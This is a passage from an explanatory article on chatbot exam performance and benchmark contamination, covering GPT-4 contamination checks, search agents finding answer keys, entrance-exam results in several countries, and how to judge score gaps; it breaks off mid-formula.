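Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on the 2025 exam is especially informative because Google released the model before the exam, so the questions can't have been in its training data. Medallists gave it 36.7 points out of 60 (61%), just above the gold standard. *ChemLabs on ChemO* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 93.6% for the same model on the same exam.

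Xu and colleagues built a system in which one copy of the model divides up the problems, others solve them, and others check the solutions. They gave the system human-checked text versions of the images, including SMILES for the molecules. They also replaced requests for drawings with requests for text, and gave partial credit on some questions where the official rules give none. The 93.6% is a good measure of what the model could do with a lot of help, but it isn't comparable with a contestant's score.

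Their human benchmark is also uncertain. They estimated a gold standard of 75% from the average and spread of scores in 2021, assuming a bell curve, but the gold standard in the actual 2025 theory results was 61%. Their system beat both figures, but a model with 65% would have beaten only the actual one.

### Choosing an answer and writing a structure

Multiple-choice questions can hide differences between models. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 61% and o1 64% on ChemBench, a widely used set of 2,634 chemistry questions that are mostly multiple-choice. The paper argues that a model can often eliminate wrong options without reasoning about the chemistry. The same two models were 37 percentage points apart on the olympiad questions with images. Those questions were also multiple-choice, so the format alone can't explain the small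 gap on ChemBench. The olympiad questions may have needed more reasoning.

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, wrote 203 difficult questions, mostly in organic chemistry. None are multiple choice, and a search engine can't find the answers. Each of ten models answered every question eight times. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average, 27.8%, followed by GPT-5 with 21.5%. Human experts got 36.3%.

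The models' main difficulty was writing molecules in SMILES. Gemini 3 Pro earned 55% of the points for calculation and counting but only 20% for working out structures. Differences in the SMILES answers explain about 82% of the variation in the models' total scores, partly because structure questions are worth so many of the points.

On a separate set of 50 simple questions, models with reasoning were about 90% accurate at predicting a substance's properties. But when the ten models had to convert a common name such as quinine to SMILES, a text notation for chemical structure, their accuracy ranged from 29% to 57%. They could often recognise a substance and describe how it behaves without being able to write down its structure.

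Chemists have software that does this conversion almost perfectly, so a model that can use it might do much better. The results, which Hu and colleagues published in November 2026, are also out of date for the strongest models, since Gemini 3 Pro was about a year old by then.

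## Questions a chatbot has seen before or can look up

Hu and colleagues wrote their chemistry questions so that a search engine couldn't find the answers. Most exams that researchers give to chatbots are past papers or practice tests, which anyone can buy or download, often with solutions. This can raise a chatbot's score, either because the questions were in its training data, which is called contamination, or because it finds them on the web during the test.

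Contamination comes from a model's training data, so it affects every chatbot that runs the model, and a tester can't switch it off. Search is a feature that some chatbots have and others don't, even when they run the same model. In spring 2023, Bing Chat and the paid version of ChatGPT both ran GPT-4, so both might have learned an old exam question in training, but only Bing Chat could look it up.

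### OpenAI's check

Before publishing GPT-4's exam scores, OpenAI looked for the questions in the model's pre-training data:

1. It removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. It picked three strings of 50 characters at random from each question, or took the whole question if it was shorter.
3. It searched the training data for these strings and counted a question as contaminated if any of the three turned up.
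4. It discarded the contaminated questions and estimated GPT-4's score from the rest.
5. It reported whichever score was lower, the one for the full exam or the one without the contaminated questions.

These are some of the results for GPT-4 with images.

| Exam | Contaminated | Full exam | Without contaminated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 | 298 |
| Biology olympiad semifinal | 3% | 87 | 87 |
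| AMC 12 | 4% | 60 | 62 |
| SAT Math | 7% | 710 | 700 |
| GRE Verbal | 25% | 169 | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 | 165 |
| LSAT | 39% | 163 | 169 |
| AP US History | 73% | 5 | 5 |
| AP English Literature | 92% | 2 | none |
| GRE Writing | 100% | 4 | none |

SAT Math is the only exam in OpenAI's full table on which GPT-4 with images did worse without the contaminated questions. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on the results. It reported the lower of the scores with and without contaminated questions, but it had no second score to compare for GRE Writing and the two AP English exams because all the essay questions were contaminated.

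The LSAT result is the most surprising. GPT-4 got 25 of the 39 contaminated questions right (64%) and 51 of the other 61 (84%), the opposite of what memorisation should produce. But the contaminated questions may have been harder, as The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, a newsletter article, points out. OpenAI could have tested this by comparing how well human candidates did on the two groups. The article adds that an LSAT without 39% of its questions is no longer an LSAT, so nobody knows how good a score of 169 on it is. OpenAI also published no contamination figures for GPT-3.5, so its tables can't show whether contamination widened the gap between the models.

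Some of the matches were probably false alarms. The check compared only the question and any accompanying text, not the answer. AP English Literature prints extracts from published poems and novels, so a question could count as contaminated just because the novel was in GPT-4's training data. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that between 1% and 47% of the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks were contaminated. Models generally did better on the contaminated questions in two of the benchmarks, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

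### What the check could miss

The Kaitchup also objects that three short strings cover very little of a long question. A bar exam question may contain 1,500 different strings of 50 characters. If the training data included one continuous fifth of such a question, a random string would fall inside that passage about 17% of the time, and all three would miss it more than half the time.

This weakness is serious for a single question but less serious for a whole exam. If GPT-4's training data had included a fifth of each of ten bar exam questions, the check would have had less than a 1% chance of missing all ten. The 0% result is therefore good evidence against widespread copying. The essay questions were also from July 2022, ten months after the cutoff for most of GPT-4's training data.

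Rewording is a bigger problem, because it can defeat the check no matter how many strings it samples. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three for her "morning meal", but the numbers stay the same.

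With spaces and symbols removed, the longest string the two versions share is "muffinsforherfriends", at 20 characters. No 50-character string can match, even though anyone who has seen one version knows the answer to the other.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on reworded versions of the MMLU test questions. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, almost the same as GPT-4's 86.4%. Training on Chinese translations of the questions raised it to 80.9%. These gains are much larger than a model would get from a few reworded questions in ordinary pre-training, because Llama 2 went through the questions 16 times in a training run devoted to them.

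OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in wording could hide a match. It also didn't check the human feedback data, which it thought was probably too small to contain any particular question.

### The Codeforces evidence

Publication dates can help test whether GPT-4 has seen a problem before, even without access to its training data. GPT-4 could have learned the solutions to programming problems published before September 2021, but hardly any published later. In their AI Snake Oil post, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a test by the software engineer Horace He, in which GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and 0 of 10 recent ones. If the date made no difference, ten successes among the 20 problems would all fall on the older ones in about one of every 185,000 such tests.

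Narayanan and Kapoor then tested GPT-4 on Codeforces problems from different parts of 2021. It regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. The easy problems are unlikely to have become so much harder within a week. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also linked to the problem's contest, with the round number off by one. It had no web access, so it must have learned this in training.

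OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent Codeforces contests, so the model's very low rating reflects how well it solved problems it hadn't seen. It would probably have been rated much higher on old contests.

A larger study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), supports this reading. The researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo more than 8,000 Codeforces problems. They counted each problem's mentions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and adjusted for difficulty. GPT-4 did better on problems with more mentions if they dated from before September 2021, but the number of mentions made no difference for later problems. If widely shared problems were just easier, the pattern should have continued after that date.

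The contrast was starker on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that usually require a program. GPT-4 solved some of the older puzzles, especially those often mentioned on GitHub, but none of the 70 or so newer ones. The newer puzzles were also hard, so contamination may not fully explain the difference.

The Codeforces results show that GPT-4 could memorise solutions. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort the questions in OpenAI's other exams by date, so the results don't show how many points memorisation added to GPT-4's LSAT or AP scores.

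### Original and published problems

Plevris and colleagues compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard did on published and unpublished maths and logic problems. Only Bard had web access. The researchers wrote 15 problems that didn't appear online, at least in the same words, and took 15 others from websites, which usually gave the solution too. Each chatbot tried every problem three times, so the maximum score on each set was 45.

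| | Original problems | Published problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 24 (53%) | 19 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | 36 (80%) | 28 (62%) |
| Bard | 18 (40%) | 36 (80%) |

Bard went from last place to first on the published problems. Plevris and colleagues think this is probably because it could find them online. They also suggest that the published set was harder, since both GPT models did worse on it. If Bard's score had fallen by the same proportion as the GPT models' scores, Bard would have got about 14 answers right instead of 36.

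The results for individual problems support the search explanation. Bard's lead over GPT-4 comes from five of the published problems, on which Bard was right in all 15 attempts and GPT-4 in two. On the other ten, GPT-4 was right 26 times and Bard 21. In one of the five, the task is to work out who won the fourth game of a pickleball tournament, given only how many games each of the three players played and that one of them played the last seven. Bard got this right every time, but it solved a much simpler problem about three people's marbles only once. This pattern would be unlikely if Bard had worked out every answer itself.

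Published material can also mislead a chatbot. In one of the original problems, water lilies double in number every two days, and a single lily takes 50 days to cover a lake. The question is how long it would take starting with two lilies, and the answer is 48 days, because one doubling is saved. Bard answered 49 all three times, which would be right if the lilies doubled every day, as they do in most versions online. GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

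The study can't show how much of Bard's improvement came from search, for several reasons:

- The two sets contain different kinds of problem. The original set is mostly arithmetic and algebra, while about half of the published set consists of logic puzzles. Bard may have been better at puzzles, and it got the original set's family riddle right every time.
- Bard's model may have learned some of the published puzzles in training. Plevris and colleagues didn't report which web pages, if any, Bard used for each answer.
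- Bard and the GPT models differ in much more than web access, so the comparison doesn't isolate search.
- Bard produced its three answers together as drafts. If they drew on the same web page, they were really one attempt.

Two problems about hens show how hard it is to match questions for difficulty. Both begin with a hen and a half laying an egg and a half in a day and a half. The published problem asks how many eggs one hen lays in one day (two-thirds), and the original one asks how many nine hens lay in nine days (54). Getting 54 normally means working out the two-thirds first, so the published problem looks easier. Yet GPT-3.5 got the original problem right three times and GPT-4 twice, while neither got the published one right. Bard got both right every time.

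A better experiment would have given Bard each published problem and a new version with different numbers, both with and without search. *Dataset of the study*, which records all 270 answers, dates them to May 2023, when Google had just moved Bard to a new model or was about to.

### When agents find the answer key

Researchers can now compare the same system with search on and off. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied programs that run many searches and read web pages before answering. Finding a question with its answer consistently helped the programs, but finding only a site that hosts the test, or only the text of a question or its source, did not consistently help.

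Most of their tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it keeps a full record of its searches.

| Questions | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Indian medical entrance exams | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| Medical specialists' exams (MedXpertQA) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the Indian questions and got about 95% of those right. Excluding those questions lowers its score to about 85%, still far above the 72.5% it got without search. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from looking up medical facts, as a doctor might, although the detection method may have missed some leaked answers. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on the tests they studied.

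A high rate of leaks doesn't necessarily mean a large gain. For 60 of 100 questions from the US licensing exam, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages that contained both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it hardly needed them. A weaker system with the same access could have gained much more. On the US questions, Tongyi had the right answer 8% of the time just before it found a page with the answer and 90% of the time just after. (The 8% is partly due to counting the agent as wrong whenever it hadn't yet given an answer.)

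### New and altered questions

If a high score depends on memorised answers, it should fall when the questions are new, and in programming it often does. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java programming tasks from before its training data ended and 32.8% of later ones. For Scala tasks, its score fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell, languages that are much rarer in training data, were low throughout and didn't show this drop. If the later tasks had merely been harder, those scores should have fallen too, though they had less room to fall.

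Ku's LSAT study found no such drop for the strongest models. GPT-5 did equally well on the new exam and the older questions, and Kimi K2 Thinking did slightly better on the new exam. Memorised answers can't add much to the score of a model that already gets nearly everything right, so these results don't rule out a larger effect on weaker models. Scores were also high on the unpublished physics test by Tufino and colleagues, but that test had no matching set of published questions for comparison.

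Testing a chatbot on an altered version of a known question takes less work than writing a new exam. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell changed details of a business school question in ways that wouldn't fool a person. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got the altered version wrong. A reader of their post tried Mitchell's prompt on GPT-4 and reported that it answered correctly every time. A single question can't show how common the problem was, but the same method would work for a whole exam if the altered questions were as hard as the originals.

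### How testers guard against both effects

Developers can remove exam questions from the training data before they train a model, rather than from the exam afterwards as OpenAI did. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a group of open models, the developers searched all their training data for questions from the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. Their software looks for runs of eight tokens that also occur in a test question, extends each match as far as possible, and gives more weight to rare phrases. A document scores higher if it also contains the answer. This is more thorough than OpenAI's check of three random strings, but the developers acknowledge that it still can't find reworded or translated questions. It also doesn't protect an exam that an outside researcher chooses later.

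Yang and colleagues' software looks for reworded test questions in a model's training data. It finds the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, then uses a strong second model, such as GPT-4, to judge whether any of them is the same question in other words. Outside researchers can't run this check on a model whose training data is secret.

Test authors sometimes put a unique marker in their files so that developers can recognise them and exclude them from training data. This works only if developers look for the marker. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had a marker in its files, but OpenAI accidentally included parts of the benchmark in GPT-4's training data and had to leave out the results.

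New exams avoid these difficulties, and some researchers now test models within days of a national exam. But later models may train on those exams. Keeping questions private protects them for longer, but then outsiders can't check the questions or the marking. Roberts and colleagues instead recommend releasing questions in stages, so that each new model can be tested on some that appeared after its training data ended.

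Turning off search is the simplest way to stop a chatbot from looking up answers, but it can't be used when testing how well the chatbot researches a question. Wang and colleagues recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of documents to search, and publishing each agent's search terms and the pages it opens. They also want test owners to require registration and forbid users from reposting the questions.

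A closed collection can still leak answers if it includes the source of the questions. Valyu, a commercial research agent that seems to rely on selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the 100 US licensing questions. On a test with questions drawn from PubMed articles, its leak rate was 78%.

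## National university entrance exams

University entrance exams have new questions every year, and in many countries researchers can compare a model's score with the marks of hundreds of thousands of candidates. In 2023, free chatbots scored about as well as an average candidate on many of these exams. By 2026, the best models were getting nearly full marks.

### Admission papers in Mexico

Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute, a large public university, sets its own admission exam, with separate papers for three groups of degrees. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models for Spanish Language* (Miranda, Pichardo-Lagunas and colleagues, 2023) tested two free chatbots on the 2023 sample papers: ChatGPT's November version, running GPT-3.5, and Bard's December version, running Gemini Pro.

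| Paper | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and physical sciences | 73 of 126 (57.9%) | 73 of 126 (57.9%) |
| Biology and medicine | 72 of 122 (59.0%) | 73 of 122 (59.8%) |
| Social sciences and administration | 83 of 126 (65.9%) | 80 of 126 (63.5%) |

GPT-3.5 and Bard were two correct answers apart over the three papers, which had 374 questions in total. On the biology and medicine paper, GPT-3.5's physics score was twice Bard's (72.7% against 36.4%), but there were only 11 physics questions, of which GPT-3.5 got eight right and Bard four. Both got 12 of the 17 physics questions right on the engineering paper. Across all three papers, GPT-3.5 answered 26 of the 36 physics questions correctly and Bard 20.

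The evidence of a difference in maths is somewhat stronger. GPT-3.5 got three more questions right than Bard on each paper, for a total of 52 out of 93 against Bard's 43, though the papers may share some questions. Bard made up the difference in English, biology and history. Miranda and colleagues conclude that Bard was better at recalling facts.

The researchers left out questions with images they couldn't describe in words, so each paper had fewer than its original 140 questions. When a chatbot didn't answer, they rephrased or clarified the question until it did. Real candidates don't get this help, so the scores may be slightly too high.

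Each course at the institute has its own cut-off. In 2022, candidates needed 70 right answers out of 130 for geophysical engineering and 98 for medicine. Both chatbots scored 57.9%, which was enough to qualify for at least half of the engineering and physical science courses. Miranda and colleagues also count them as qualifying for a quarter of the courses in biology and medicine, but by the paper's own figures that would have taken 60.4%, slightly more than either chatbot scored.

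### Vietnam's graduation exam in 2023

Vietnamese students take a national exam at the end of high school, and universities use the marks for admission. In *VNHSGE*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2023) collected questions from this exam and similar ones to test language models. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Bing Chat on five exam papers in each of nine subjects, prompting both for an answer letter and an explanation.

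*ChatGPT is Good but Bing Chat is Better for Vietnamese Students* (Dao and Le, 2023) compared the results with students' marks. The last column here is the mean of the students' yearly averages from 2019 to 2023, converted from marks out of 10.

| Subject | ChatGPT | Bing Chat | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58.8% | 60.0% | 63% |
| Literature | 68.0% | 56.8% | 64% |
| English | 79.2% | 92.4% | 51% |
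| Physics | 61.0% | 66.0% | 64% |
| Chemistry | 48.0% | 52.5% | 64% |
| Biology | 58.0% | 69.0% | 54% |
| History | 56.5% | 88.5% | 54% |
| Geography | 61.5% | 79.5% | 65% |
| Civic education | 70.5% | 85.5% | 80% |

Bing Chat beat ChatGPT in eight of the nine subjects, although it had scored lower on the GRE. The differences between subjects may explain this. Bing Chat's biggest lead was in history, where it answered 177 of 200 questions correctly to ChatGPT's 113. GPT-4 may have known more history, or Bing Chat may have found published answers online, as Dao and colleagues suggest. Its lead in mathematics, where looking up facts helps less, was only three questions out of 250.

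Bing Chat's lead over ChatGPT also varied from one year's exam to another. In history, it was 40 percentage points on the 2019 exam but only 15 on the 2023 exam, because ChatGPT's score rose from 42.5% to 77.5%. A study that used only one year's exam could have given a very different impression of the two chatbots.

ChatGPT did better than Bing Chat in literature, which consists of reading questions and essays. Dao and Le think Bing Chat's design as a search engine made it less suited to this subject. This result is less certain than the others because the literature scores come from only 30 questions and marking an essay takes judgement. Dao and Le write that Bing Chat outperformed students in literature, but their figures show it below the student average in four of the five years.

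The comparison with students has two other weaknesses. First, all students take mathematics, literature and English, but they choose either the sciences or the social subjects, so the averages for physics and history come from different groups. Second, the chatbots and students appear to have taken different exam papers in 2023. Dao and colleagues published the chatbots' 2023 scores on 20 May, but students didn't sit the exam until late June, so the chatbots must have taken a sample paper. *Đánh Giá ChatGPT trong việc Giải Đề Thi Minh Họa* (2024), a study of the 2023 sample papers, supports this because its literature score for ChatGPT, 6.47 out of 10, almost matches Dao and Le's 6.48.

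ChatGPT's score of 58.8% in mathematics hides a steep drop as the questions got harder. Dao and Le (2023), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of ChatGPT in Mathematical Reasoning and Problem Solving*, divided the 250 questions into four levels:

| Level | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 103 | 83% |
| Comprehension | 77 | 62% |
| Application | 41 | 27% |
| High application | 29 | 10% |

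ChatGPT did about as well as random guessing would on the application questions, and it got only about three of the 29 hardest questions right. Its overall score was close to the students' average because 72% of the questions were at the two easier levels.

The same study reports a higher "success rate" of 70% for ChatGPT on the SAT. That number appears to be GPT-3.5's percentile in OpenAI's table rather than its share of right answers, so it can't be compared with 58.8%.

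### Adding Bard to the comparison

Two other studies included Bard. *Performance Comparison of Large Language Models on VNHSGE English Dataset* (Dao, 2023) tested all three chatbots on the 250 English questions. Bing Chat got 92.4% right, Bard 86% and ChatGPT 79.2%. On 243 of the questions, at least one chatbot was right.

ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard all did badly on the first four questions of each paper, which test pronunciation and stress. One question lists "maintained", "promoted", "required" and "argued", and the test-taker must pick the word whose ending sounds different. The answer is "promoted", the only one in which "-ed" is a separate syllable. ChatGPT and Bing Chat chose "argued", and Bard chose "maintained". The models were trained mostly on written text, in which the four endings look the same. The exam also underlines the part of each word to compare, and the underlining may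 have been lost when the researchers converted the questions to plain text.

Bard scored lowest in biology. *Evaluation of Google Bard on Vietnamese High School Biology Examination* (Trương, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that it got 49.5% of 200 questions right, compared with Dao and Le's scores of 58% for ChatGPT and 69% for Bing Chat. But Bard didn't support Vietnamese then, so Trương and colleagues first put its questions through Google Translate. One translation turned a segment of DNA into "a paragraph of DNA molecules that brings encryption information". Bard got that question right, but other translations may have lowered its score. On the English questions, which needed no translation, Bard had got 17 more right than ChatGPT. The biology result was therefore a good reason for Vietnamese students to be cautious about using Bard in 2023, but it is weak evidence that Bard knew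 less biology than ChatGPT.

### Three tests from 2026

Three tests of newer systems show that the design of such comparisons still varies widely. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes a reporter's test for The Korea Times on South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test. The Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News tested eight chatbots on the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and published the results in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) marked eight models by the official rules of Vietnam's graduation exam.

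| | South Korea | China | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | One paid and two free chatbots | Best web version of eight chatbots | Eight models, without a chatbot |
| Settings and tools | Different for each chatbot; Claude ran code | Same prompt, highest thinking setting | Same prompts, different sampling settings |
| Date | November 2026, the day after the exam | June 2026, within three weeks of the exam | 2026, with papers from 2025 and 2026 |
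| Question papers | Exam papers uploaded as PDF files | Versions circulating online | Official papers |
| Marking | Official answer key | Official rules, with two teachers marking written answers blind | Official answer key and mark scale |

### Korea: paid and free chatbots

The Korean test had 28 English reading questions, without the listening part, and 46 mathematics questions, which included three elective sections even though a candidate takes only one. Claude Opus 5.5, a paid model set to "High" effort, got all 74 questions right. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right, and the free version of ChatGPT got 60, with all 28 in English and 32 of 46 in mathematics.

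The free chatbots left blank or marked as unconfirmed most of the questions they missed. Perplexity left two blank because it couldn't read a chart and a graph in the PDF files, and got one geometry question wrong. ChatGPT marked 12 of its maths answers as unconfirmed and got two others wrong, so 32 of the 34 answers it committed to were right (94%). An exam gives no marks for admitting doubt, but a student using ChatGPT for revision would probably rather see those 12 answers marked as unconfirmed than presented as certain.

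Claude had the same kind of trouble with the files. By its own account, the formulas came through as garbled text, so it turned the pages into images and read those. It also ran Python code on two probability questions to list every case and check its answers. Human candidates have no computer, and Jung doesn't report that the other two chatbots ran code. Some of Claude's 14-question lead over ChatGPT in mathematics may therefore come from better file handling and tools rather than better mathematics.

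The test also can't show how the three companies' models compare, because it compared a paid model with free products, and Perplexity runs models made by several companies. Claude's three-question lead over Perplexity is small enough to change on another attempt. Jung says this was not a controlled ranking. The speeds are also rough, since Claude's time of less than five minutes was its own estimate. Still, the questions were only a day old, so the models can't have learned the answers in training.

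### China: essays and proofs marked by teachers

The gaokao requires long written answers, so scores depend more on the markers. Yangcheng Evening News had two experienced teachers mark the essays and worked solutions without knowing which chatbot had written them. Each chatbot answered once, with no follow-up questions or editing.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, from the Chinese company iFlytek, tied for first among models that took the science subjects, with 708 points out of 750. Gemini 3.5 Flash came third, ahead of Doubao 2.1 Turbo and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Among models that took history, politics and geography instead, only Spark X2 scored above 700.

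The newspaper didn't have the official exam papers, so it compiled the questions from several versions circulating online and warns that they may differ from the real ones. It also lacked a complete Guangdong geography paper, so it used one from Shandong province. This substitution affects only the history group, not the tie at 708. All eight chatbots got the same questions, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with human candidates. The newspaper doesn't mention whether it turned off web search.

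The Chinese essay marks ranged only from 53 to 57 out of 60. Qwen 3.7 Max got the highest mark despite losing a point for writing 1,228 characters. GLM-5.2 got the lowest, partly for using familiar examples without specific details. With marks this close, a slightly stricter or more generous teacher could have broken the tie at 708 or changed the order of several chatbots.

Spark X2 correctly solved the hardest mathematics question on the gaokao but got 15 of 17 points because it used a symbol from university mathematics. The gaokao tests what students have learned at school, so examiners can penalise a method that a mathematician would accept.

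A multiple-choice question hides the method entirely. 智东西's *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, reports that Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao got 150 out of 150 on the same national maths paper. One question gives 12 numbers: 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19. The candidate has to divide them into six pairs whose sums increase by a constant amount *d*, and choose 2, 4, 6 or 8 for *d*. Yuanbao tested the four options instead of deriving the answer. The numbers add up to 108, so if the smallest sum is *u*,

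$$2u + 5d = 36$$

With *d* = 2, the smallest sum would be 13, which is impossible because two odd numbers have an even sum. With *d* = 6, it would be 3, but no pair adds up to less than 4. With *d* = 8, it would be negative. That leaves *d* = 4, and the pairs exist, beginning with 3 + 5 = 8 and 1 + 11 = 12.

Students use the same trick, and it earns full marks. The article also found small gaps in Yuanbao's reasoning on two other questions, but Yuanbao lost no marks for them because only the final answers counted. The article's comparison with other models is of little use because it doesn't name them. The article, too, relied on questions that candidates had recalled and posted online.

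### Vietnam: marks for complete answers

Vietnam changed its exam in 2025. In most subjects, 4 of the 10 points now come from four questions, each with four statements to mark true or false. Marking all four statements correctly earns 1 point, three earns 0.50, two earns 0.25 and one earns 0.10. This scoring favors candidates who know one topic thoroughly over those who half-know two.

Nguyen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 84.2% of these statements correctly. If each right statement were worth a quarter of a point, it would average about 0.84 points per question. To estimate its mark under the official rule, suppose that it has the same chance *p* of getting each statement right and that its errors are independent. There are four ways to get exactly one statement wrong, six ways to get two wrong and four ways to get three wrong, so the expected mark is

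$$p^4 + 0.50 \times 4p^3(1-p) + 0.25 \times 6p^2(1-p)^2 + 0.10 \times 4p(1-p)^3$$

With *p* = 0.842, the four terms are about 0.503, 0.189, 0.027 and 0.001, which add up to 0.72. The model would get full marks on only about half of the questions, although it gets 84% of the statements right. The GRE gives no credit for an incomplete answer, so the same accuracy would score only the first term, 0.50.

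Claude Haiku 4.5 actually averaged 0.735, slightly more than 0.72. Its errors must have been somewhat concentrated in the same questions, probably because some questions were harder than others. That helps under this rule, because a second mistake in a question costs less than a first mistake in another one. The same calculation for other models gives these results:

| Model | Statements right | Points if errors were independent | Points earned |
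|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 0.947 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5% | 0.876 | 0.881 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6% | 0.860 | 0.884 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 0.719 | 0.735 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6% | 0.593 | 0.597 |

The rule can change the models' ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 got more statements right than Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, but earned slightly fewer points because its errors were more spread out. The rule also widens some gaps. GPT-5.5 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 12.5 percentage points on single statements and by 21 in points earned.

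In an extreme case from the 2026 biology paper, Qwen3.5-27B and a fixed pattern of answers each got 11 of the 16 statements right. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same pattern to every question without reading the questions. Qwen got three, two, three and three statements right on the four questions, which earned 1.75 points. The fixed pattern got two, four, one and four right and earned 2.35.

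The scoring rule penalizes small mistakes heavily but gives guessers more marks than an ordinary question with four options would. Someone who tosses a coin for every statement gets all four right in one question out of 16 on average, but partial marks raise their expected score to 0.31 points per question, compared with 0.25 on an ordinary question. The official answers are also unevenly split between true and false. In mathematics, the first statement was true in every question that Nguyen and colleagues checked.

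Vietnam's education ministry publishes how many candidates got each mark, so the researchers could also calculate percentiles for each paper. On the 2025 history paper, Qwen3.5-27B was at the 77th percentile under the official rule, but would have been at the 90th if its statements had earned proportional credit. The percentile for a given mark also varied greatly between years. A mark of 6 in economics and law beat 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026, when the paper was much harder.

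The strongest models scored too close to full marks to compare them well. On the 18 exam papers that the researchers had in full, Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.67 out of 10 and GPT-5.5 averaged 9.64, and each got full marks on eight. The models may have seen the 2025 papers in training, but the researchers found no significant sign that the models did worse on the 2026 papers, after allowing for the change in difficulty.

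The models' weak subjects have also changed. In 2023, mathematics was among the chatbots' weaker subjects in Vietnam, and history was one of Bing Chat's best. In 2025, Qwen3.5-27B got 10 out of 10 in mathematics, the hardest of the 18 papers for students, who averaged 4.78. The model's lowest percentile was in history.

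## How to read a score difference between two chatbots

Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.03 marks out of 10 more than GPT-5.5 on Vietnam's graduation papers, a gap too small to rank the models. GPT-4 got 35 more questions right than ChatGPT, out of 137, on the GRE practice questions of 2023, which is too large a gap to be luck. Most published gaps are somewhere in between, and judging them takes a little arithmetic and a close look at how the testers ran the exam.

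### The cases side by side

The gaps here are in percentage points. All but the last three rows use models from 2023, so those scores are history.

| Exam | Questions | Attempts at each | Tools | Marking | Gap between generations | Gap between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 200 | 18 (GPT-4) | None | Answer key | GPT-4 over ChatGPT: 26.5 | |
| GRE quantitative | 137 | 1 | Bing Chat could search | Answer key, no part marks | GPT-4 over ChatGPT: 25.5 | ChatGPT over Bing Chat: 8.8 |
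| Force Concept Inventory | 30 | 1 | None | Answer key | GPT-4 over GPT-3.5: 43.3 | |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 1 | None | Answer key | GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, without images: 23.3 | |
| Maths and logic, original | 15 | 3 | Bard could search | Final answer only | GPT-4 over GPT-3.5: 26.7 | GPT-4 over Bard: 40.0 |
| Maths and logic, published | 15 | 3 | Bard could search | Final answer only | GPT-4 over GPT-3.5: 20.0 | Bard over GPT-4: 17.8 |
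| Mexican admission papers | 374 | Repeated until answered | Bard could search | Answer key | | GPT-3.5 over Bard: 0.5 |
| Relative motion (physics) | 21 | 30 | None | Answer key | | Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5.2: 16 |
| Gaokao Chinese essay | 1 | 1 | Search possible | Two teachers, blind | | Qwen 3.7 Max over GLM-5.2: 6.7 |
| Korean entrance exam | 74 | 1 | Claude ran code | Answer key | | Claude over Perplexity: 4.1; over ChatGPT: 18.9 |

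GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by at least 20 points in every row that compares them. The exams had between 15 and 200 questions and covered very different subjects, so a quirk of any one test can't explain the lead.

The gaps between rival chatbots vary much more, from half a point to 40 points, and whether GPT-4 or Bard scores higher depends on the set of problems. GPT-5.2 trails by 16 points in physics, but by about four when its reasoning is on.

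### The margin of error

An exam is a sample of the questions that the examiners could have set. A chatbot that got 60% on one paper might have got 55% or 65% on another paper of the same difficulty. Suppose two chatbots answer shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of *n*₁ and *n*₂ questions correctly. The 95% interval for the difference is

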